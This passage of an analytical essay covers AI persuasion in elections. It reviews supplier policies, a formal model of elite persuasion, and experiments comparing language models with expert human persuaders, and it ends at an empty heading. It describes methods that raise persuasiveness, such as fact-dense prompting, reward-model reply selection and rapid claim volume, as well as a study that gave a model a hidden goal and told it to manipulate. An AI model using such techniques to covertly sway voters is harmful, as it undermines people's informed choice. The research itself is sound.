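When both sides use the same few models, the companies that build them may gain power over the election. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will and won't argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. If a model refused some of one side's requests and this lowered that side's effect from 2% to 1.5%, the other side would gain 25,000 votes in the earlier example, possibly without either campaign noticing.

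AI companies already decide what campaigns may do with their models. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported campaign work that people directed, but prohibited political advertisements, mass-produced campaign content and targeting of narrow groups. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, prohibited automated campaign messages, personalised targeting and asking for votes. Such rules apply to every party but don't necessarily affect them equally. For example, a ban on automated messages hardly matters to a candidate with thousands of volunteers.

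A supplier can also change its rules. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic has removed its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, though deceptive targeting remains prohibited. The change takes effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections. The old ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). That seems a good reason for the change, but a company could also loosen its rules for a worse reason.

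Enforcement can be uneven too. *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*, an article in the Turkish business publication Ekonomim, reports that 39 candidates for Congress had declared payments for OpenAI subscriptions. Two said they had used the subscriptions to make advertisements, which OpenAI prohibits. In some tests, ChatGPT wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and then refused an identical request on the same day. This looks more like unreliable filtering than favouritism, but it still gives some campaigns help that others don't get.

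Suppliers also influence voters who ask chatbots for advice directly. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when a nonprofit tested seven major chatbots before the midterms, 5.9% of their answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, and ChatGPT to about one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through a connection meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared this connection with the ordinary website and found similar results. If one party's supporters preferred the less accurate chatbot, more of them might miss a deadline, even if nobody intended it.

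Some chatbot suppliers have political aims. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that the most popular chatbots have tried to appear neutral, while others, including Elon Musk's Grok, have explicitly sought to reflect their owners' views. Users would have trouble detecting a subtler bias. Rafael Batista, a researcher, told NPR that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

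Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that critics on the American right accuse AI companies of bias against conservatives, which makes anything the companies do about elections politically risky. Even a supplier that wanted to be fair might adjust its models to please whoever could punish it.

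The conflict of interest is clearest when voters or legislators are deciding how to regulate AI. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed two bills on AI in elections. A public endorsement is ordinary lobbying, but it would be much more troubling if ChatGPT favoured the company's position when users asked for a neutral explanation of a bill.

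A supplier has the most power when campaigns have no alternative. But campaigns can switch to a competitor, or run a published model on their own computers, where the developer can't refuse individual requests. The supplier may still have an advantage if its model is much more persuasive than the alternatives.

### Kunievsky's model of persuasion over time

A persuader who wins one contest usually faces another. In Kunievsky's December 2025 model, a ruling elite goes through a series of policy decisions. A share *p* of the public supports policy 1, and everyone else supports policy 0. The policy with majority support passes, and the elite chooses if *p* is exactly one half.

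In each period, the elite learns which of two policies it wants. As before, that policy is worth *H* to the elite and the other is worth nothing, and shifting support by *x* costs *c*(*x*). The largest shift worth paying for is therefore Δ, where *c*(Δ) = *H*.

Let *c*(*x*) = *kx*² and *H* = 1. If *k* = 25, then Δ = 0.2, and the elite can afford to win whenever at least 30% of the public already supports its policy. If *k* = 4, then Δ = 0.5, and the elite can afford to raise support from zero to 50%.

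An elite that expects to change its mind may pay to weaken its own majority. Suppose *k* = 25, the elite wants policy 1 today, and 70% of the public agrees. In the next period, the elite is equally likely to want either policy. Suppose also that it leaves opinion alone today. If it still wants policy 1 in the next period, it gains 1 at no cost, because it already has a majority. If it wants policy 0, moving support from 70% to 50% costs 25 × 0.2² = 1, which cancels the gain from the policy. Its expected gain next period is therefore 0.5.

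The elite could instead spend 0.11 now to lower support for policy 1 to about 63%. It would still get policy 1 today, and a later change to policy 0 would cost only 0.44. Its expected gain next period would rise to 0.78, leaving it 0.17 better off overall if it values both periods equally. An even split protects the elite if it later wants to switch, because it can then get either policy cheaply.

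Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however many periods follow. When persuasion costs less, the elite is willing to shrink larger majorities. In the two-period example, it would leave a 90% majority alone if the cost parameter *k* were 25, but would reduce it to about 77% if *k* were 4.

When two elites that always want opposite policies take turns in power, the second can cheaply reverse the first's policy if opinion is left near an even split. The first may therefore prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority large enough that reversing it would cost the second elite at least as much as the policy is worth. With *k* = 25, a semi-lock requires 70% support.

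Suppose policy 1 has 60% support. The first elite wants it today and has an 80% chance of still wanting it next period. If the first elite does nothing, the second will get its way next period. Raising support to 70% takes 0.25 from the first elite's payoff and adds an expected 0.8. This only partly locks in the first elite's advantage, because that elite may change its mind, and the second elite will then want policy 1.

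Cheaper persuasion makes a lock harder to build. With *k* = 4, the first elite would need unanimous support to deter the second, and with any lower *k* even unanimous support would not be enough. In Kunievsky's simulations of long-running competition, elites with very cheap persuasion therefore move the public towards an even split, as a single elite would.

The model only partly fits elections. The two elites alternate in power on a fixed schedule, so public opinion decides which policy passes but not who governs. Only the elite in power can persuade anyone, and both elites face the same costs. In an election, parties campaign at the same time with different resources, so we can't use the model to predict whether their efforts would cancel out.

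It also allows only two policies, which rules out compromise. By its measure, an evenly divided public is as polarised as possible, even if nobody feels strongly about the issue. Real voters might be harder to manage, since they care about many issues and a campaign that persuades them on one may lose their support on another.

The assumption that opinion stays where the elite puts it is even more doubtful. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If most of a shift disappears before the next decision, an elite gains little by shaping opinion in advance and would do better to win the support it needs just before each decision. The formula for Δ would still apply, because it concerns only one decision at a time.

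### If the winner would have been the same

Suppose two equal campaigns in the 51-to-49 race each win over 100,000 voters from the other. The result is still 51 to 49, but 200,000 people have changed their votes. If the device works equally well for any conclusion, the candidates' merits didn't cause those changes.

Parties also learn from election results. Winners usually treat the result as support for their programme, and losers try to work out what voters disliked about theirs. Both will learn less if more votes reflect the quality of the persuasion.

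Cheap persuasion may also give governments less reason to perform well. If a failed policy loses a government two points of support, and persuasion can win them back for less than it costs to fix the policy, the government may leave the policy as it is. The opposition can use cheap persuasion too, but then both parties have a reason to spend money on it that they could have spent on developing better policies.

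One could reply that elections matter mainly because they let the public remove a government peacefully, and that they still do this when the effects of rival campaigns cancel out. Voters have also always responded to slogans and good looks. This reply is fairly convincing when the device has changed 2% of the votes, since the other 98% still depend on whatever voters cared about before. It is much weaker if machines account for most of the votes, as in Fung and Lessig's contest between Clogger and Dogger.

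### Accepting the result

Belief in a powerful persuader could do damage even if none existed. In a 51-to-49 race, the loser would only have to claim that a machine changed the minds of just over one voter in a hundred. A recount couldn't disprove this, because ballots show how people voted but not why.

Losing candidates have already made similar claims. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed his defeat on a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person. They also cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce general trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a particular candidate. Whether distrust leads people to reject a result probably depends a lot on what the losing candidate says.

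Candidates rarely disclose their use of AI, which makes these claims more plausible. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one statement about AI use in all the campaign-website text they searched, and none in 505 posts on X whose images their tools had identified as AI-generated. Twenty-six states had passed laws on AI content in elections by 2025, but nearly all cover only deceptive material. Across all offices, candidates subject to these laws did not use measurably less AI content.

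Ekonomim reports that campaigns are reluctant to disclose their use of AI because voters trust AI-made messages less. Hiding it, however, may reduce trust in all campaigns.

Some claims would be easier to check if campaigns published how many people they reached. If the winner of the 51-to-49 race had held 170,000 AI conversations, they could have decided the result only if about 59% of them had changed a vote. Campaigns that use these systems can already see the conversations, so they could publish the number without revealing what any voter said.

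## How persuasive are language models in conversation?

The number of votes a campaign gains from 170,000 conversations with voters depends on how far each conversation moves a person's opinion. Researchers have measured this in randomised experiments, and the main ones had more than 120,000 participants in total. In the largest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a language model for about nine minutes moved opinions on British political issues by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points.

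Those are immediate effects on paid participants. They shrink a great deal over the following months, and few voters may want such conversations in ordinary life. Still, these effects are the best available measure of how much a model can persuade someone who is paying attention to it.

### Conversations, messages and advertisements

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven. Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written for the same purpose. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) further than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.6 points (52%) further with its larger GPT-4.5. The messages alone must therefore have moved opinion by about seven points, which is most of the effect of a conversation.

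Voters may hold firmer opinions of famous candidates than of policies they seldom think about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, more than 2,300 people in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to the participant's political preferences.

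The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The effect was weaker in the United States than in Canada and Poland, perhaps because American voters had already heard so much about Harris and Trump. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the models seemed to have more effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted, and that factual arguments worked better than talk about personality. The conversations changed preferences even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

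Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier studies, whose participants may have differed. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared advertisements and chatbots within one experiment. They asked participants whether immigrants who are in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share who agreed by 13.5 points, and a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for a video. This second comparison is weaker because the video failed to display and the researchers had to adapt a figure from their own earlier study.

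These figures are for people who came to agree, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. People also spent much longer with the chatbot than with the video. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant, which take several minutes to read and type. The video was probably more persuasive per minute.

### Model size, training, prompts and personal data

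If the largest models were always the most persuasive, it would matter a great deal, because only a few companies can build them. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave openly available models the same conversational training, so that they differed mainly in the computing power used to build them. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasiveness by about 1.8 points. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the increase was about 1.6 points.

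*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier study of single written messages, found sharply diminishing returns, with the leading models barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The two results agree more than they seem to, because if every tenfold increase in computing adds the same 1.6 points, each extra unit adds less than the one before. At that rate, a model built with a hundred times the computing would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive than those in the 2025 experiments.

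Changes a developer makes to a model after its initial training can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both much larger by outside estimates.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In one method, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which made no measurable difference to how persuasive it was. The other method used a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method added 2.3 points for open models but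 only about 0.6 for commercial ones. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about six points to about nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could train and run a highly persuasive system without the safeguards on commercial models. This seems right, but their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a large commercial model helped the small one at every turn of the conversation.

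The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers gave models one of eight prompts, the simplest of which just told them to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple prompt. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening.

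Personal data added very little to the model's persuasiveness. Many warnings about AI persuasion, including Fung and Lessig's story of Clogger, assume that messages fitted to each voter will be especially powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues tried telling the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with age, party and other details, and using a reward model that took those details into account. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point.

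Matz and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In one of their studies, participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to a politician who used matching messages, about $2 in every $100 for a typical difference in ideology. But that study compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so the messages that didn't match were aimed at somebody else. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised arguments with ordinary ones, which is a smaller contrast. A conversation also adapts to whatever the person says, so a profile has less to add. As *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out, tailoring relies on different groups responding differently to the same message, and researchers dispute how much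 they do.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system built only to persuade, combining the most effective model, prompt and training, would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Language models against expert persuaders

Comparing language models with skilled people is the best way to tell whether the models offer a campaign anything it could not already hire people to do. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments used the same kind of ratings as the 2025 study. In text conversations of about 14 minutes, either a person or a model argued for one of ten British policy proposals. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner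 was human.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them used the prompt that had worked best in 2025, which told them to supply information. They faced five groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople chosen at random | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
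| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI as a training partner | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders had several advantages. The tournament winners had come through four rounds against more than a thousand other people. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, and all the other persuaders had to argue for the same ones. The best-performing experts won up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how close their effect came to the AI's.

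The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Some would have changed their answer anyway, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the 48%.

Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive, although practice against computers has improved human play in board games. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations with a note of how much each had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims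 per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after it.

The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one version, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. The difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way.

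This result also limits what we can learn from the contest about human skill. People talk much faster than they type, so a debater or canvasser who could speak might do better or have more opportunity to build trust. To stop persuaders using AI-generated text, the researchers also used chat software that prevented them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, but a real campaign worker would have a file of such answers. The persuaders were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and friends or trusted professionals might do better.

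### Evidence that the number of claims matters

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it supplied more information. They counted claims that someone could verify, such as a figure for a policy's cost. The AI made about 37 of these per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. A fit that close is easier to get with 13 averages than with thousands of individuals, but the same pattern held among the human groups alone.

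After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to write slowly and briefly, participants rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned 11.8 points lower. Their rating of how well it understood them fell by only 6.8 points, and they thought it seemed more human.

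The 2025 experiments had already suggested this explanation. Prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them use more facts, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, increasing the number of claims from 12 to 37 should have added 7.5 points, but the full-speed AI's advantage over the slowed one was only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and counting methods, but it suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones.

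None of this proves that claims cause the persuasion. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of claims they contained. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed words and claims together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, but nobody had randomly assigned a model to write long messages with few facts.

We also can't tell from the data why more claims would work. Each one might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people would be responding to the content. But they might instead assume that a position with so many claims behind it must be strong, without weighing each one. A persuader who deliberately relied on that mental shortcut would be much closer to manipulation.

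### Accuracy and whether people can judge it

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its scores on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. However, several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
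|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | No clear effect | +4.9 |

Size was an exception, because among models with the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But GPT-4.5, one of the largest commercial models, made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time in one experiment, about as often as the small Llama model.

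With the most persuasive combinations, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven. In the average condition, they made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one.

The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making more claims, not the reason for the models' success. Across the experiments, among models that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive. Nor did one model become more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

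Models' ability to persuade without lying is only mildly reassuring if lies work just as well. In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. Participants said they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

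In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues also found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can draw on imbalances in models' knowledge and so spread errors unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful.

People seem to discount sources they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Distrust here made people less willing to accept a well-supported answer, so it is a poor substitute for being able to tell which claims are true.

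### Why studies disagree about the value of facts

Chen and colleagues tested the prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which told models to use facts, and found no overall benefit. Their two experiments in 2025 covered seven models and 19,145 people. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who agreed with it by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The prompt raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7. It lowered Gemini's slightly and cut GPT-5's almost in half, from 20.4 to 11.0.

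The gains are too uncertain to rely on, but the loss for OpenAI's models probably isn't due to chance, since GPT-4.1 also did worse with the factual prompt in the first experiment. The most likely explanation is that the best instructions for a model depend on what it does without them. With the simple prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest that people act, for example by signing a petition or calling their representative, and this tactic had the strongest association with changed opinions. The factual prompt may have replaced a more effective approach. But the model may also have suggested acting only once a person had started to agree.

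Chen and colleagues also found that conversations that relied more on named sources or figures, as rated by a language model on a five-point scale, were no more persuasive than others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues counted every statement that someone could check, and a conversation can contain dozens of those without citing a source for any of them. Chen and colleagues also used only two issues, both familiar in American politics, so participants may have heard most of the facts before.

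The models ranked similarly in both experiments, with Claude at the top and Grok usually at the bottom. Small differences between generations mean little, since Grok 4's effect on the minimum wage question was 12.7 points in the first experiment and 10.7 in the second. The newest models in any of the studies discussed here were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released more capable ones, so these results may not apply to the current leading models.

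### Donations and petitions

People can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up, so the change may not predict what they do. In the last of the four experiments with experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

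The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. But the sum was small, participants had only just received it, and the canvassers were working by text. The result is good evidence that AI can influence choices about money, but weak evidence about larger or regular donations.

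*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, to test AI persuasion with 14,779 adults in the UK. Signing meant opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

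The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but had the smallest effect on signatures of the eight methods, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques had the largest, at 23.7 points. There was no clear correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but one would have been hard to find among eight methods that all worked fairly well.

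The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from those who already had. The conversations therefore persuaded opponents and got supporters to act. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss the second effect, and we may learn little from the number of claims about how to achieve it.

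### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Language models would be more worrying if they persuaded best by frightening people or making them feel guilty than if they persuaded best with facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested which is the case in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

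In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and attacks on outsiders. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive.

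The manipulative model used these tactics more than three times as often as the other model, but it was usually no more effective. On public policy, both models changed more minds than the cards, with no significant difference between the two. The manipulative model did better on some measures in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacking outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These were correlations, and a model might have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

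Results also varied by subject and country. The AI had its largest advantage over the cards in finance and its smallest in health, where participants found it repetitive and the cards were unusually persuasive. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries on most measures. Nearly all the other experiments were in Britain or North America, so their figures may not apply elsewhere.

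The experiment compared crude manipulation with a subtler kind, so it doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective. Both versions of the model concealed their goal and presented only one side of the case, so both were manipulative under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The results suggest that a persuader gains little from emotional pressure when giving one-sided information in a friendly way works about as well.

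### Argument or mind control?

Unlike the ray in the dam example, the models in these experiments had to give people something to think about, and they lost their advantage over skilled humans when they could not provide more of it than the humans did. About half of the people who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking with one of the most persuasive systems yet tested. Some of the persuasion was probably rational, and people who heard several accurate facts for the first time may be better informed.

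But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections. People may be trying to respond to reasons but be unable to tell good ones from bad ones. If so, the side that makes more claims gains an advantage even if its reasons are no better.

A model can also produce claims to support almost any conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which chatbots talked people into them. It remains uncertain how much harder it is to argue for the false side, because most of the experiments used policy questions with no agreed answer. If it is much harder, cheap persuasion would on balance help people reach the truth, but if it is only slightly harder, these systems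 would be able to persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as truths, much like the imagined device, even though they never bypass anyone's thinking.

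## Does the effect survive outside experiments?

In the experiments, researchers paid people to hold a conversation and measured their opinions minutes later. A campaign has to get the attention of people who would rather do something else, and the change in their opinions has to last until polling day. Researchers have measured the effect per person fairly well, but they know much less about how much of it lasts and how many people a campaign can reach.

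### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their contests between AI and human persuaders to answer the same questions again. In the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 people did, about two-thirds of the original participants. Most had held their conversations about ten months earlier, and the rest about five. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

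The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The researchers calculated that the AI had retained 14% of its immediate effect and the humans 5%, and that the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. A campaign would gain very little by using AI instead of skilled people ten months before an election.

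About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. Participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval runs from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more, so part of the original 14.7-pence advantage may have survived.

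The small lasting effect on opinions makes it less likely that participants just reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, a common doubt about these experiments. Few people would keep that up for ten months. The lasting effect also counts a little against the idea that the AI persuades by rushing people, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human one. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered the follow-up in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the original experiments.

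More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,198 Americans. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally. Others watched either a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy or an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of the participants answered the questions again.

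| Persuader | Delay | Share of the immediate effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2025 British experiments | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbot on immigration, Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video, same experiment | 5 weeks | 56% |
| AI, contests with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, same contests | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The 57% depends on how one measures opinion. It comes from the average answer to three questions on a five-point scale. On the single question about college fees, the share of people who agreed was about 13 percentage points higher than in the comparison group straight after the conversation and about 5 points higher five weeks later, which is less than 40% of the original effect.

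A large part of the change seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part fades slowly. If people lost 60% of a shift every month, roughly the rate in the 2025 experiments, almost nothing would remain after ten months, rather than 14%. However, the 60% and 14% figures come from different models and participants.

Persuasion may fade even faster when the target is a feeling. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, in which some chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy and others with a bot about cats and dogs. The chat about Republicans increased warmth towards them, but most of the increase had gone a week later. The remaining effect, about 0.15 standard deviations, was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

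A persuader could make up for forgetting by talking to the same person again. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves someone ten points, that 40% of any shift survives until the next month, and that the effects add up. Eventually, the person's opinion would be 16.7 points from its starting point just after each conversation and 6.7 points from it just before the next. But later conversations might persuade less if people get bored, or more if they grow attached to the chatbot and trust it more. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short partisan article or video can last up to a week. It concluded that detecting a build-up from repeated exposure would require an unrealistic number of participants.

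### Reaching people who are not paid to listen

An essay from December 2025, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's total effect usually depends more on how many people it reaches than on how much it persuades each one, because reach varies much more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

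Language models fit this pattern so far. Based on estimates from the 2025 British experiments, even a system built only to persuade would have just over twice the effect of a single written message. By comparison, a post that spreads from 10,000 readers to a million reaches a hundred times as many people.

The argument is weaker when persuaders already reach everyone they can. If both parties in a swing state contact every voter they can find, neither can reach a hundred times as many people, and a message that persuades twice as well may be the only advantage left. But very few persuaders are in that position, and a long conversation is much harder to spread than a post.

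Participants in the contests with experts earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. They had volunteered for online studies, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. A voter who gets a text can stop reading after the first line. Hackenburg and colleagues say the experimental conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and they warn that people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. Platforms that verify users' identities could also keep an AI persuader from reaching its targets.

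Chen and colleagues tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey by buying advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For $199.74, they got 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. When they offered $1 for taking part, 102 people typed at least one statement, but only 73 typed a second. Those 73 were 0.9% of the 8,253 users who had seen the advertisement, a lower rate than the 1.7% who replied to the AI texts in the West Virginia congressional race.

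A campaign has to buy attention because it can't make somebody else's assistant argue for it. Companies that run popular assistants already have their users' attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and people already ask them about politics.

### The cost of one persuaded voter

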